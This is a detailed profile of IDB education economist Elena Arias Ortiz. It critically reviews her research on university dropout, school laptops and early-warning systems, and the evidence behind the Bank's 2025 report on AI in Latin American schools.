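# Elena Arias Ortiz: an education economist at the Inter-American Development Bank and her work on AI in schools

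## Education and posts at the Inter-American Development Bank

Elena Arias Ortiz is an economist at the Inter-American Development Bank (IDB), a multilateral bank that lends to and advises governments in Latin America and the Caribbean. She has worked in its Education Division since December 2012. She is the first author of *AI and Education* (2025), the Bank's report on AI in the region's schools, which she wrote with six colleagues. She also helped coordinate *Usos y efectos de la inteligencia artificial en educación*, a paper for the Bank's responsible-AI initiative, fAIr LAC, and the Bank lists her as a contributor to its January 2025 AI framework. Some of her work appears under the name Elena Arias.

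### The Bank and its education specialists

The Inter-American Development Bank (IDB), founded in 1959, mainly provides long-term finance for economic, social and institutional development. It also does research and gives policy advice, technical assistance and training, according to *Inter-American Development Bank*, a partner profile by the education charity Education Above All. The Bank is part of the IDB Group and works mainly with the public sector, while its sister institutions IDB Invest and IDB Lab support private companies and new ventures respectively. An education specialist at the Bank therefore spends much of her time with ministries.

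The Education Division prepares education loans, advises ministries and publishes research on schooling. Its chief is Mercedes Mateo, a political scientist who, according to the Inter-American Dialogue's *Mercedes Mateo*, leads a team of specialists supporting the transformation of the region's school systems. In November 2017, for example, the Inter-American Development Bank approved a loan for Panama to overhaul the education ministry's information systems, improve how the country monitors school quality, give teaching support to the weakest schools, and maintain and equip four large school complexes. Arias Ortiz has no known link to this loan. The Bank also runs "technical cooperations", much smaller projects, often funded by grants, that pay for consultants, data, pilots and workshops.

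A specialist's job includes all of this work. Mariana Alfonso, who has held the same title as Arias Ortiz, led the Bank's dialogue with the education sector in Peru, supported its education work in the other Andean countries, co-led the Division's research on teacher quality and helped colleagues design impact evaluations, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Mariana Alfonso*. The same staff work on research and lending. A 2013 project document by Vegas, Arias and colleagues, *Education Statistics and Indicators for Latin America and the Caribbean*, connects the two, stating that better data would strengthen the Bank's position in its talks with governments, "which in turn should increase the Bank's lending". Readers of the Division's publications should probably keep in mind that the advice comes from people with unusually good access to ministries and their records, and also from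 an institution that finances some of what it recommends.

The 2025 report is one of the Bank's "Technical Notes", a category for policy analysis. According to Vegas and colleagues, the Division publishes its data analysis online as technical notes and working papers. A technical note offers evidence and recommendations that do not bind borrowing governments, and it is not a peer-reviewed journal article.

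### Training in Brussels

Arias Ortiz earned a master's degree in economic analysis and a doctorate in economics at the Université libre de Bruxelles. Her doctoral thesis was *Essays on the economics of higher education: determinants of success, dropout and degree completion* (Arias, 2010). The university dates it to 17 December 2010 and lists Catherine Dehon as supervisor and Marjorie Gassner as chair of the jury.

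The thesis is about investment in human capital, the economist's term for the knowledge and skills people build through schooling and work. A student who stays at university gives up time and wages now for a return later. Arias asked how the school, the parents and the student each influence that investment, especially in higher education. Her other stated aim was to apply and develop econometric methods suited to the peculiarities of education data. She had already published a journal article on the first topic in 2008, *What are the Factors of Success at University?*, about first-year students in Brussels.

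Before joining the IDB, she worked as a consultant for the World Bank, the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) and the European Commission. Her public profiles don't list the dates or subjects of this work. She started at the IDB only eleven months after her thesis, so she may well have done some of the consulting during her doctorate.

### The Young Professionals Program and the move to education

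She entered the IDB in November 2011 through its Young Professionals Program, which the Bank set up in 1970 and regards as a starting point for a career there. The Inter-American Development Bank's *IDB opens registration for Young Professionals Program* gives the terms for the next intake, for which applications closed on 1 March 2012. Applicants could be no older than 32, or 35 if they were Afro-descendant or Indigenous, and needed at least two years of experience in a field such as economic or social development. Successful applicants signed a 24-month contract as full employees, after which the Bank could offer them a permanent position. An undated Devex guide, *The IDB's Young Professionals Program*, reports about 4,000 candidates for eight to 12 places.

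Participants work in two departments in turn. According to *Development Banks Entry Programs*, from the careers site Global Peace Careers, the Bank chooses the first placement based on its needs and the recruit's skills, and the Bank and the recruit agree on the second. Arias Ortiz's first placement was in the Competitiveness and Innovation Division. She moved to the Education Division in December 2012, according to *Elena Arias Ortiz*, the Mexican university Tecnológico de Monterrey's profile of her as a 2022 juror for its education prize. She had joined thirteen months earlier and was about halfway through a 24-month contract, so the Education Division, where she stayed, was very likely her second placement, and she had a say in it if the usual arrangement held.

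### Projects in the Education Division

The 2013 statistics project came within a year of Arias Ortiz's arrival at the bank. Emiliana Vegas led it, with Arias Ortiz as her alternate. Countries in the region collected school censuses, household surveys and test results in different formats, some of them irregularly, and ministries often could not use the data they already had. Most of the project's US$675,000 budget was for a store of education data from across the region and a public website to make the data usable. The remaining US$160,000 was for planning a permanent research centre.

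By 2015 she was leading the follow-up. *Laboratorio de Innovación e Investigación en Educación*, which she wrote with Jaimovich and colleagues, proposed a regional laboratory to produce and circulate evidence on education policy. Governments had asked the Bank for such a body at the Summit of the Americas in Panama that April. Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Ecuador, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay were to take part at first. The Bank was to contribute US$950,000, and Fundación Chile, the non-profit running the project, US$420,000 in kind. The laboratory was meant to change how ministries make decisions. Its targets for mid-2018 included twelve participating countries, six research publications, and a modest 500 website visits a month and 50 downloads.

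AI became an explicit budget line in 2024 with *Empoderar la Educación*, a regional Inter-American Development Bank project on digital transformation. Arias Ortiz headed its team of nineteen, and El Salvador and Suriname were the pilot countries. Of the US$300,000 total, US$160,000 was for equipping and connecting schools: a map of school locations, a guide to buying and managing devices, a method for costing digital learning and a tool for assessing teachers' digital skills. The other US$140,000 was for AI. It covered a survey of promising applications, case studies, a workshop, and the design and evaluation of a small preliminary pilot. Half of the AI money, US$70,000, was for the pilot. The bank approved the project on 26 July 2024 and now lists it as closed.

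Figures in the same document help explain why an education economist at a development bank would work on AI. Digital components featured in 40 per cent of the Bank's education operations in 2016, in 60 per cent in 2020, and in all of those approved from 2021 to 2023. Governments were already borrowing for devices and platforms, and they needed advice on what to do with AI. Arias Ortiz has also served as alternate leader of *From Korea to LAC*, another of the Bank's digital education projects. Gabriela Gambi, who led that project, was Arias Ortiz's alternate on the 2024 one.

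### Job titles

Her exact rank is harder to pin down than her employer. Three titles are in circulation.

| Title | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| Education Senior Associate | World Economic Forum profile |
| Senior Education Specialist | Tecnológico de Monterrey's 2022 profile; both IDB blog profiles; speaker list of the Bank's AI policy dialogue |
| Lead Specialist in Education | Agenda of the same AI policy dialogue |

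The World Economic Forum's profile, *Elena Arias Ortiz*, calls her a "senior associate" and gives no other biography. The title is probably out of date, because a 2026 copy of the profile still used it years after other organisations had begun calling her a specialist.

The choice between "senior" and "lead" is less clear. A lead specialist would normally rank above a senior one, so the agenda could reflect a promotion. But the Inter-American Development Bank's *Regional Dialogue on AI Policies in Latin America and the Caribbean* also gives other people inconsistent titles. Virginia Snyder of the IDB is a sector advisor in the agenda and a lead specialist in the speaker list, and Karine Perset of the OECD has two different job descriptions. The most recent evidence is a 2026 copy of Arias Ortiz's profile on the Research Department's blog, the Inter-American Development Bank's *Elena Arias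 Ortiz*, which still has "Senior Education Specialist". That biography may be out of date, because it matches the 2025 text on the Bank's education blog word for word, and her latest post on the research blog is from March 2023. "Senior Education Specialist" has the most support, though she may have been promoted without the blogs being updated.

### From higher education to skills and digital tools

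Her stated research interests have changed too. In 2022 Tecnológico de Monterrey described her research as primarily about the economics of higher education, the field of her thesis. A later profile on the Inter-American Development Bank's education blog, *Elena Arias Ortiz*, instead lists skills development, students' transition into higher education and work, and the use of digital tools to improve learning.

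Her biography seems to have changed after 2022 to reflect work she was already doing. The Monterrey profile separated her research from her work at the Bank, which it described as technology in education and young people's transition to higher education and work. The 2024 project document cites a 2014 paper on classroom technology that she wrote with Julián Cristia, an economist in the Bank's Research Department. By 2019 the two were blogging about computer games and mathematics. Her posts on the education blog from 2024 and 2025 are about school data systems, student assessment, school finance in Jamaica and AI.

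### Randomised trials and standard deviations

Economists who study schools lean heavily on two ideas, and most claims about whether a piece of classroom software "works" depend on both.

The first is the randomised trial, in which researchers draw lots to give half of a group of schools a program, such as one for mathematics, while the other half carry on as before. If schools decided for themselves whether to buy the program, those that did might get better results anyway because they had more money or a keener head teacher. When chance decides, the two halves should be alike on average in everything else, including things nobody thought to measure. A later gap in results can then be attributed to the program, though luck in the draw may account for some of it.

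The second is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores are spread. If eight pupils score 20, 40, 40, 40, 50, 50, 70 and 90 on a test, their average is 50. The squares of their distances from 50 average 400, and the standard deviation is the square root of that, 20 points.

Suppose a trial uses this test and scores across all its pupils again have a standard deviation of 20 points. If pupils in the program schools average 54 and those in the other schools average 50, the effect is 4 points, or 4 ÷ 20 = 0.2 standard deviations. On a test with a standard deviation of 100, a gain of 20 points would be the same size. Researchers use this unit because it lets them compare programs tested with different exams. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.2 would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about 58th place out of 100, counting from the bottom.

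The size of the trial also matters, and adding schools helps more than adding pupils because pupils in one school share teachers and a neighbourhood. If school averages have a standard deviation of 10 points, then with fifty schools on each side the 4-point gain has a 95 per cent margin of error of about 4 points either way, just small enough to rule out zero. With ten schools on each side, the margin grows to nearly 9 points, and the same gain could easily be due to chance.

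Numbers like these are a reason to treat the AI part of the 2024 project as groundwork. Its US$70,000 budget covered a "pre-pilot" and a quantitative evaluation of it. The team expected the work to produce, among other results, material for designing a later randomised trial of AI's effect on learning.

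## Research on dropout, learning tests and school technology

Arias Ortiz had published research for about sixteen years before the 2024 AI project, nearly always with co-authors. She studied who leaves education early and what helps pupils learn, beginning with university students in Brussels.

### Who finishes university

French-speaking Belgium is a good place to study dropout because almost anyone can start a degree. Fees are low, only the engineering faculty sets an entrance exam, and nearly 60 per cent of those who finish general secondary school enrol at university. But on average 58 per cent of students fail or drop out in the first year, according to a ministry figure quoted in a talk by Bruffaerts (2012), *Est-il possible d’amoindrir l’impact du passé scolaire et du niveau socio-économique*.

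In their 2008 article, Arias Ortiz and Catherine Dehon, her thesis supervisor, estimated what makes students at the Université libre de Bruxelles likely to pass their first year. They used data on about 6,000 students who entered in 1997–98 and 2001–02. Family background mattered, above all the mother's education and the father's occupation. Foreign students did as well as Belgians from similar families, and one group of Europeans who had come to Belgium for the degree did much better.

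Bruffaerts, who worked at the same university, objected that this was a deterministic view of success, since no student can change her mother's schooling. With Dehon and another colleague, he surveyed 203 first-year economics and management students about their work habits. When he added those habits to a model of background and school record, its pseudo-R², a rough measure of fit, rose from 0.30 to 0.52. His objection seems fair, but the size of the increase is doubtful because he had a small sample and relied on students' own accounts of how hard they worked.

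Students who pass the first year may still leave without a degree. In *The Roads to Success*, Arias Ortiz and Dehon (2011) followed 5,822 students from the same two intakes through their whole university careers, using twelve years of administrative records and a voluntary survey at enrolment. They used survival analysis to calculate the share of students enrolled at the start of each year who left during it, called the hazard.

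Of the 2,973 students on four-year degrees, 888 (30 per cent) left after their first year. Another 422 left after the second year, 20 per cent of the 2,085 who remained. The dropout rate among students still enrolled fell below 5 per cent in years four and five, then rose to almost 12 per cent in year seven, when few remained. Overall, 55 per cent of the four-year group left without a degree, and only 18 per cent passed the first year and graduated on time.

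Earlier studies of dropout had often treated graduates as if researchers had lost track of them. But a graduate can no longer drop out, so graduation and dropout are competing outcomes. Arias Ortiz and Dehon estimated them together, which changed some results. Foreign students' odds of getting a degree rather than staying enrolled were about half those of Belgians, but they were not significantly more likely to drop out, because they stayed longer without finishing. The estimated effect of being a woman on graduation had the opposite sign in a simpler model that ignored the competition between outcomes.

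For four-year students, the strongest predictors of dropping out were these:

- **Field of study.** Health science students had more than three times the odds of leaving of students in the social sciences and humanities.
- **School mathematics.** Fewer than five hours a week at secondary school raised the odds of leaving by 83 per cent in the first year and more than doubled them in the third. The effect had faded by the fifth.
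- **Falling behind at school.** Students who had reached university at the normal age had 63 per cent lower odds of leaving in their second year.
- **Type of secondary school.** Those from the older, more rigid "traditionnel" system had 45 per cent lower odds than those from the flexible "rénové" one.

Family background had smaller effects. Having a mother with a higher-education degree cut the odds of dropping out by 17 per cent and raised the odds of graduating by 30 per cent, while having an unemployed father raised the odds of dropping out by 36 per cent. Arias Ortiz and Dehon took this as a sign that poorer students cannot afford to stay enrolled after a setback, even where fees are low. That is plausible, though both dropout estimates are only marginally significant.

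The results also call for caution because the full model covers only the 1,196 students with complete information, and 24 per cent of them dropped out in the first year, against 30 per cent of the whole intake. The university did not track students after they left, so some "dropouts" may have graduated elsewhere. Among students who failed their first year and re-enrolled, 49 per cent of those who changed field eventually graduated, against 38 per cent of those who repeated the same one. This result still looks useful to a university, but students were not assigned to switch, and those who did may differ in other ways.

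Some later studies in Brussels used the same approach. In *Are dropout and degree completion in doctoral study significantly dependent on type* (2014), van der Haert, Arias and colleagues examined how doctoral students' funding relates to dropout and completion. Dehon and Lebouteiller used the method to study the university's change from study years to credits in *A Comparison between Two Systems of University Education* (2024).

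Arias Ortiz briefly studied firms during her first IDB placement. *Innovation for economic performance* (Arias Ortiz, Crespi and colleagues, 2013) described which Latin American manufacturers innovate and invest in research. *Productivity in Services in Latin America and the Caribbean* (Arias-Ortiz, Crespi and colleagues, 2014) found that the average firm in a typical service industry was 8.8 per cent as productive as the leading American firms, measured by sales per worker.

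### Laptops with and without a plan

By then Arias Ortiz was in the Education Division. Between 2006 and 2012, 20 of the Bank's 26 borrowing countries ran programs to give pupils more computers, mostly one per child, and public schools in the region received about 10 million laptops. In *O BID e a tecnologia para melhorar a aprendizagem*, Arias Ortiz and Cristia (2014) tried to find out which kinds of program raise test scores. The Bank wanted the answer to guide its own lending.

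They sorted programs by how much the designers had decided in advance. In a "guided" program, the designers set the subject, the software and the weekly schedule. An unguided program supplies devices, perhaps with internet access and some general training, and teachers or pupils decide the rest.

The One Laptop per Child initiative put cheap personal laptops into schools in 40 countries. Peru's government handed out 900,000 of them, according to Arias and Cristia on the Bank's blog. The program there was unguided. Teachers in rural primary schools got their own laptop and a week of training, but little advice on how to use the machines in lessons. In a guided program in India, fourth-graders spent two hours a week on mathematics games that adjusted to their level. Local coordinators with five days' training supervised them but were not supposed to teach any mathematics. The program cost about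 US$15 a pupil per year and raised mathematics scores by 0.35 standard deviations. Peru paid US$188 for each laptop alone, and an early evaluation found no measurable gain in mathematics or language.

Two cases are weak evidence, so Arias Ortiz and Cristia pooled the results of 15 experiments from developing countries in a meta-analysis, an average that gives more weight to more precise studies.

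| Effect on test scores, in standard deviations | Guided use (11 experiments) | Unguided use (4 experiments) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and language together | 0.17 | 0.04 (not significant) |
| Mathematics | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Language | 0.15 | 0.02 (not significant) |
| Range across experiments | −0.48 to 0.37 | 0.00 to 0.09 |

An American third-grader gains about 0.4 standard deviations in a year, so the guided programs added roughly two fifths of a school year of learning and the unguided ones a tenth. Arias Ortiz and Cristia compared their results with an earlier review of other school programs, such as smaller classes and teacher training. Guided technology ranked first of ten types, while unguided technology ranked above only cash grants for teaching materials.

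In *To Guide or Not To Guide Technology Use* (2014), Arias Ortiz and Cristia explain that guidance matters because computers tend to go unused without it. Guided use can also lower scores. In one Indian experiment, scores fell by 0.48 standard deviations when an hour at the computer replaced one of the three hours of daily teaching. They rose by 0.25 when the same kind of hour was added to normal lessons, though that estimate was too imprecise to rule out zero. The two economists therefore wanted governments to run small pilots before buying at scale.

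The headline claim that guided programs are about four times as effective as unguided ones is less certain than it sounds, because the true effect of unguided programs, estimated at 0.04 standard deviations, could easily be zero. The difference between the two groups is a better measure, and it stayed between 0.09 and 0.13 standard deviations when Arias Ortiz and Cristia controlled for factors such as program length and country. With only 15 experiments, however, they could add just one set of controls at a time. Ten of the eleven guided programs were in India or China, while three of the four unguided ones were in Latin America. Most of the guided programs also gave pupils extra time on the subject, which might help even without a computer.

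Arias Ortiz and Cristia reviewed the eleven loans with a technology component that the Bank had approved between 1998 and 2013. The technology components totaled US$187.7 million, and they concluded that most of this money had gone on equipment that schools then used without guidance. They proposed that future loans start from a specific learning goal and fit the equipment, content and training to it.

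### Ten years of One Laptop per Child

Defenders of the Peruvian program had one good reply to the early results, which was that teachers might need years to learn what to do with the computers. Cristia, Ibarrarán and colleagues (2017), in *Technology and Child Development*, had measured the effects after only 15 months, in 318 schools where the program had raised the number of computers per pupil from 0.12 to 1.18.

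Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues (2025) tested that in *Laptops in the Long Run*. Cristia was one of the five authors, but Arias Ortiz was not. The study followed the 531 rural primary schools in a randomised trial, using records up to 2019. Academic performance did not improve at any point. Children from the laptop schools were no more likely to complete primary or secondary school or to enrol at university.

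A later summary by the same team, *The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2026), reports that the data rule out a gain of more than 0.05 standard deviations on the national second-grade exams. The share of pupils moving up a grade each year fell by one percentage point. Comparison schools also got some laptops from 2011, reaching 0.4 per pupil by 2019, which would make any effect harder to detect. But the results were the same for the earlier years, when the gap in access was wider.

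A survey of 140 of the schools in 2013 helps explain the failure. Teachers were supposed to get 40 hours of training. Those in the laptop schools were 35 percentage points more likely to have had some, but their digital skills were no better. Laptop use rose only a little in class but by 20 percentage points at home. Children became better at operating the program's laptop, barely better with an ordinary desktop computer and no better with the internet.

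That last finding makes one result in the 2014 review somewhat less encouraging. Two unguided programs had raised digital skills by an average of 0.61 standard deviations, but Arias Ortiz and Cristia had already suspected that one of the tests measured familiarity with the laptop's special software.

The follow-up is strong evidence against the idea that laptops used without guidance eventually help pupils. It provides less evidence about guided use, which Peru did not try in these schools. Cueto and colleagues note that successful programs elsewhere often used structured sessions after school, and that much less is known about improving ordinary lessons with technology. They suggest AI as one option to test in ordinary lessons, because it might adapt teaching to each pupil.

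### Test scores

The case for intervening in schools is that many pupils learn little. All eight Latin American countries that took part in the 2012 round of PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, finished among the bottom 14 of 65 in mathematics.

Arias Ortiz later co-wrote analyses of PISA 2022. About three in four of the region's 15-year-old students fell below basic proficiency in mathematics, the level at which students can convert a price into another currency, for example. The region trailed the OECD average by about five school years.

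Converting PISA scores into school years is imprecise. By the usual rule of thumb, 20 points equal one year, so a five-year gap is about 100 points, or roughly one standard deviation on the test's original scale. If the average guided program from the 2014 review had its full effect on PISA scores, which no one has shown, it would close about a sixth of the gap.

In a 2022 post, Emma Näslund-Hadley and Arias Ortiz warned of a "lost generation" and proposed three strategies for helping children recover the learning they had missed while schools were closed during the pandemic. In October 2024, Arias Ortiz returned to the measurement of learning in a post on the Inter-American Development Bank's education blog, written with Ximena Dueñas, Cecilia Giambruno and Angela López. They open with a maxim attributed to the physicist Lord Kelvin, "What is not measured cannot be improved", and argue that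 better assessment can improve schooling.

The Peruvian study shows that measurement can also go on for ten years without anything improving. PISA tests a sample of 15-year-olds every few years, so although ministers can use the results to spot a national problem with mathematics, head teachers can't use them to identify which children need help. A ministry needs records on every pupil to do that.

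### School records and early warnings

An education management information system is the set of databases and software a ministry uses to track pupils, teachers, schools and money. Arias Ortiz has written about these systems repeatedly. In a May 2024 post, her last on the subject before the AI report, she, Neil Butcher, Cynthia Hobbs and Alison Zimmermann argued for designing them around the needs of learners. If a system gives each child a permanent number, the ministry can follow that child from one year and one school to the next, much as Arias Ortiz and Dehon followed students through the Brussels records.

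In 2021 she and her colleagues worked on using such records to protect students' school careers, which means identifying students who are at risk of dropping out and acting before they leave. An early-warning system is the tool for identifying these students.

The ministry first combines its existing records on each pupil, such as age, grade, repeated years, absences and marks, with data about the school. It then checks, for example, which of last year's sixth-graders appear in the seventh-grade register, and a statistical model estimates which combinations of facts were associated with being missing from it. The model gives each of this year's sixth-graders a risk score between 0 and 1. Officials choose a cut-off, perhaps based on how many children the schools can help, and send each school the names of its pupils who score above it. A teacher may then visit the family, or the school may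 help with enrolment or a scholarship.

Flagging every pupil with low marks would be simpler than using the model, but it would miss many of those who drop out. In Guatemala, according to the World Bank's *Who will drop out of school?*, half the pupils in the bottom quarter of a sixth-grade exam dropped out, but so did a fifth of those in the top quarter. Targeting bad schools would not work well either, because more than half of the children who left after sixth grade were spread across 70 per cent of the country's primary schools.

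The best evidence on these systems in the region comes from other researchers. Adelman, Haimovich and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting school dropout with administrative data*, built models for Guatemala and Honduras that correctly identified 80 per cent of the sixth-graders who went on to drop out. Such models would also flag some children who were going to stay, and the 80 per cent figure doesn't show how many. That number matters because a model could identify every future dropout simply by flagging every child.

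Guatemala then tried acting on the warnings in a randomised trial of 4,000 schools. Dropout fell by 4 per cent in the schools the program covered. In *Scalable Early Warning Systems for School Dropout Prevention*, Haimovich, Vazquez and Adelman describe the effect as relatively modest but consider the program promising because it cost less than US$3 per student and worked at scale.

The 4 per cent is a share of the children who would otherwise have left, so in the imaginary group above it means 12 fewer dropouts out of 300. The model could identify 240 of those 300 children in advance, but the program would keep only 12 of them in school, or fewer if some of the 12 were not among those identified. Predicting dropout is evidently easier than preventing it. Even so, at US$3 for each of the 1,000 pupils, the program would cost no more than US$250 per dropout prevented, which is not much more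 than the price of one of Peru's laptops.

Her work on school records connects to AI through risk scores, which are predictions from data. Machine learning can make these predictions without anyone specifying beforehand which combinations of facts matter. A ministry that still counts pupils school by school on paper forms doesn't have the data to train a model, but one with pupil numbers, linked registers and a few years of history can try it fairly cheaply. The model will also learn from any errors and biases in the records.

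## The 2025 report on AI in education

*AI and Education* is a report for ministry officials deciding whether AI is worth paying for. Arias Ortiz wrote it with Nicolás Castro, Tatiana Forero, Gabriela Gambi, Cecilia Giambruno, Marcelo Pérez-Alfaro and Daniel Rodríguez-Segura, and the Bank published it on 23 April 2025.

The report's seven authors state that the opinions are their own and not necessarily those of the Bank, its board or the countries it represents. But they are close to the Bank, whose Education Division published the report, and they recommend several tools that the Bank helped to build or adapt, including a cost calculator and a questionnaire on teachers' digital skills.

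*AI and Education* asks whether AI will change schooling or disappoint, as One Laptop per Child and other school technology did. It makes no forecast, but argues that the outcome depends on the quality of the research and on how carefully governments introduce and monitor AI. Much of the report explains how to do that.

*IA e Educação*, the Portuguese edition of the 2025 report by Arias Ortiz, Castro and colleagues, defines AI broadly. The definition includes programs that find patterns in data, such as those that predict dropout, and tools that generate text, such as ChatGPT. The report covers the use of AI in teaching but not lessons about AI.

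### Goals first, tools last

The report starts from three policy goals: more learning in class, more young people enrolled and finishing school, and better use of money and teachers' time. The region struggles with all three. Pupils from the poorest fifth of families are almost four school years behind their better-off peers, and a third of young people do not finish upper secondary school. Vietnam and Turkey spend about as much on education as Latin American countries do but get much better results in mathematics.

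Arias Ortiz and colleagues advise ministries that have picked a goal to ask what technology does better than the alternatives. They find three strengths: fitting exercises to each pupil's level, reaching people far away and managing large systems. In 2013 only 27 per cent of Uruguay's primary pupils had English lessons with a teacher in the room. Nearly all now have English lessons, many by video link with teachers abroad, and pupils taught by video do about as well in national tests as those taught in person. In India, live remote lessons reached almost 2,000 schools and improved learning for less than US$2 a pupil per year. In another Indian study, pupils scored 16 to 20 percentage points higher on paper tests run by teachers than when independent monitors retested them. Testing on tablets removed much of the gap.

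The failures they report are just as useful to a ministry. Costa Rica tried a new way of teaching seventh-grade geometry, and some schools also got interactive whiteboards, computer labs or laptops. No group improved, and scores fell where schools combined the new method with technology. In Chile, researchers used WhatsApp to encourage final-year students to become teachers. Messages from people worked very well, but a chatbot with similar content had much smaller effects, most of them too small to distinguish from zero.

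Study time also matters. An Indian program that adjusted to each pupil's level raised scores when children used it after school. When pupils used it during the school day in a later study, average scores did not rise, although the weakest pupils improved in mathematics. Extra study time may therefore explain part of the original success, as it may for the programs that Arias Ortiz and Cristia reviewed in 2014. The successful programs in the 2025 report usually kept pupils on the platform for at least 20 to 30 minutes a session, but doubling the time in Russia brought no visible benefit.

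A ministry chooses a tool only after these steps. It should also write down how the tool is supposed to solve the problem, an explanation economists call a theory of change. For example, if software is meant to save teachers planning time, someone should check that planning time falls and that teachers spend the saved hours on their pupils.

The report then applies the same three goals to AI. It describes lesson-planning tools in Brazil and Chile, software that listens to lessons and advises the teacher, and automatic translation for pupils who speak indigenous languages. Most of this is about what AI could do. For teaching, the report's case that AI can raise results depends on two randomised trials.

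### A mathematics tutor in Ghana

Rori is a mathematics tutor that pupils message on WhatsApp. It offers more than 500 short lessons, each with an explanation and practice questions. A pupil who gets stuck receives a hint and then a worked solution. Language models help it interpret typed messages, so pupils can write freely instead of pressing buttons.

Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues (2024), in *Effective and Scalable Math Support*, tested Rori in 11 schools in Ghana, five of which were chosen at random to use it. Pupils in those five schools used Rori on a phone for two 30-minute sessions a week during study hall, in addition to their normal mathematics lessons. Both groups took the same 35-question test in February and August 2023. Rori pupils improved by 5.13 points on average and the others by 2.12, a difference of 3.01 points, or 0.36 standard deviations. Rori cost about US$5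 for each additional pupil.

Arias Ortiz and colleagues get the main result right but are careless with some details. They write in the main text that pupils used Rori once a week, but a box in the same chapter gives the correct figure, twice a week. They also write that the 0.36 gain was more than double the comparison group's improvement. The Rori pupils' total improvement was 2.4 times as large as the comparison group's, but the part that Rori added was only 1.4 times as large.

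A bigger concern is the small number of schools. Henkel and colleagues calculated statistical significance as if they had assigned pupils individually, which gives a margin of error of about 1.2 points either way. But they assigned whole schools, so the true margin is wider. If differences between schools accounted for a tenth of the variation in pupils' gains, the margin would be about 3.2 points. A gain of 3.01 would fall just within that, so it could be due to chance. The one-tenth figure is an assumption, and the true share may be lower.

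A quarter of the 637 pupils who took the first test missed the last one. The share was 30 per cent in the Rori schools and 20 per cent in the others, and the pupils who missed it had started with lower scores. One of the four researchers worked for Rising Academies, which runs the schools and created Rori. The comparison pupils also had no extra hour of mathematics practice, so the trial can't separate the effect of the AI from that of the additional time. Henkel and colleagues call their study preliminary and ask readers to interpret it judiciously. Arias Ortiz and colleagues present the result with more confidence, though US$5 a pupil is cheap enough to justify repeating the trial in Latin America.

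### Essay feedback in Brazil

The second trial is much stronger. *Experimental Evidence on Artificial Intelligence in the Classroom* (Ferman, Lima and Riva, 2020) covered 178 public schools and about 19,000 final-year students in the state of Espírito Santo. The students were preparing for the essay in ENEM, Brazil's national university entrance exam. In the essay, they have to argue a position on a social problem and propose a policy. Teachers spend many hours marking these essays, and public school students do far worse on them than private school students.

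Students in the two AI groups had five practice essays to write on a platform called Letrus, and 75 to 80 per cent submitted each one. The software immediately flagged spelling mistakes and informal language. In 55 schools, it also gave a score and selected comments from a database. In another 55, paid human graders gave the final score and personal comments about three days later. The remaining 68 schools had no access to the platform. The state had distributed 8,000 laptops across all three groups, so the trial measured the effect of the feedback program rather than the effect of having more computers.

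J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials, reports the results in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Learning in Brazil*. The effects on scores below are in standard deviations.

| Compared with schools without the platform | Software and human graders | Software alone |
|---|---|---|
| Whole essay score | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Grammar, spelling and structure | 0.07 | 0.06 |
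| Analysis | no effect | 0.06 |
| Policy proposal | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Additional practice essays per student | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Teachers who felt their time was very insufficient (23% without the platform) | 9% | about the same |

An effect of 0.09 would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 54th percentile. This effect is modest, but it closed an estimated 9 per cent of the gap between public and private schools. Ferman and colleagues found no sign that extra essay practice harmed results in other subjects.

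Adding human graders to the software did not raise students' scores any further. Arias Ortiz and colleagues conclude that the software was advanced enough, in this case, to replace human grading. Ferman and colleagues are more cautious. Their study's design cannot show whether the software would have worked without human help or whether the students' own teachers filled in for the graders. They think the teachers probably did. With or without the graders, students who used the platform discussed about 35 per cent more essays individually with their teachers than students who did not use it. The graders seem to have saved teachers time, which the software alone did not. A ministry can therefore probably do without hired graders if it keeps its teachers involved.

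Espírito Santo reached a similar conclusion and, from 2020, used the results to justify buying the software-only version, which could reach almost 30,000 students a year, according to J-PAL. The state had chosen the trial schools partly for their readiness to use online technology, so other schools may find the software harder to adopt. J-PAL later reported that the tool flagged errors and sped up routine editing while teachers gave more individual feedback.

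*AI and Education* responds to the excitement over generative AI since 2022, but the Brazilian software dates from 2019 and picked its comments from a list. Rori also led pupils through a fixed set of lessons. A ministry can learn little from either trial about a chatbot that writes its own explanations or will do the homework if asked.

In a more recent trial, *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026), 11 teaching assistants gave essay feedback to 354 undergraduates, some of it with AI suggestions that the assistants could accept, edit or reject. Students whose assistants had the suggestions revised their essays better than those who received purely human feedback. This result is compatible with the Brazilian one, because the Brazilian study tested the effect of adding people to AI, while this trial tested the effect of adding AI to human feedback. The Brazilian study is the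 more demanding test because it used scores from the official exam, which students took without help from software.

### Five conditions and three stages

Even a tool that passes a trial can fail in schools that lack the basics. Arias Ortiz and colleagues list five conditions for a digital program to work. Schools need suitable devices, which pupils can share, and an internet connection good enough for lessons. Schools also need digital materials that fit the curriculum, and the team advises testing these before buying because some products never work as advertised. Teachers need the skills to use the technology and to teach with it. The fifth condition is governance, meaning clear responsibilities, sound data systems and money for upkeep. Uruguay spends about 5 per cent of its basic-education budget on maintaining Ceibal, its national digital education program.

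The most precise of the five is "meaningful connectivity", which means a school should have 1 megabit per second (Mbps) for every pupil in its busiest shift and a strong wireless signal in every teaching space. Many schools in the region teach one group in the morning and another in the afternoon. A school with 300 pupils in the morning and 200 in the afternoon needs 300 Mbps.

With that connection, all 300 morning pupils could browse the web at once, or 150 could be online with 50 of them using video, or 75 could all use video. These examples are consistent with 1 Mbps per pupil for browsing and 4 Mbps for video, since 75 × 4 = 300 and (50 × 4) + (100 × 1) = 300.

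AI may need more bandwidth. The report recommends at least 5 Mbps for chatbots and 10 Mbps for voice assistants, but doesn't make clear whether these speeds are per user. If they are, only 60 pupils at the same school, or two classes of 30, could use a chatbot at once. A minimum of 5 Mbps per pupil seems too high for a text-based tutor, because Rori ran on basic phones with slow mobile data.

The report also describes three stages that a school system passes through. In the access stage, the government is still supplying equipment, connections and basic training. In the use stage, teachers and pupils begin to use the technology regularly. In the integration stage, technology is part of everyday teaching and school management.

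| Condition | Access | Use | Integration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devices | Few, old or poor | Mostly in computer rooms or at set times | Widely available and suited to lessons |
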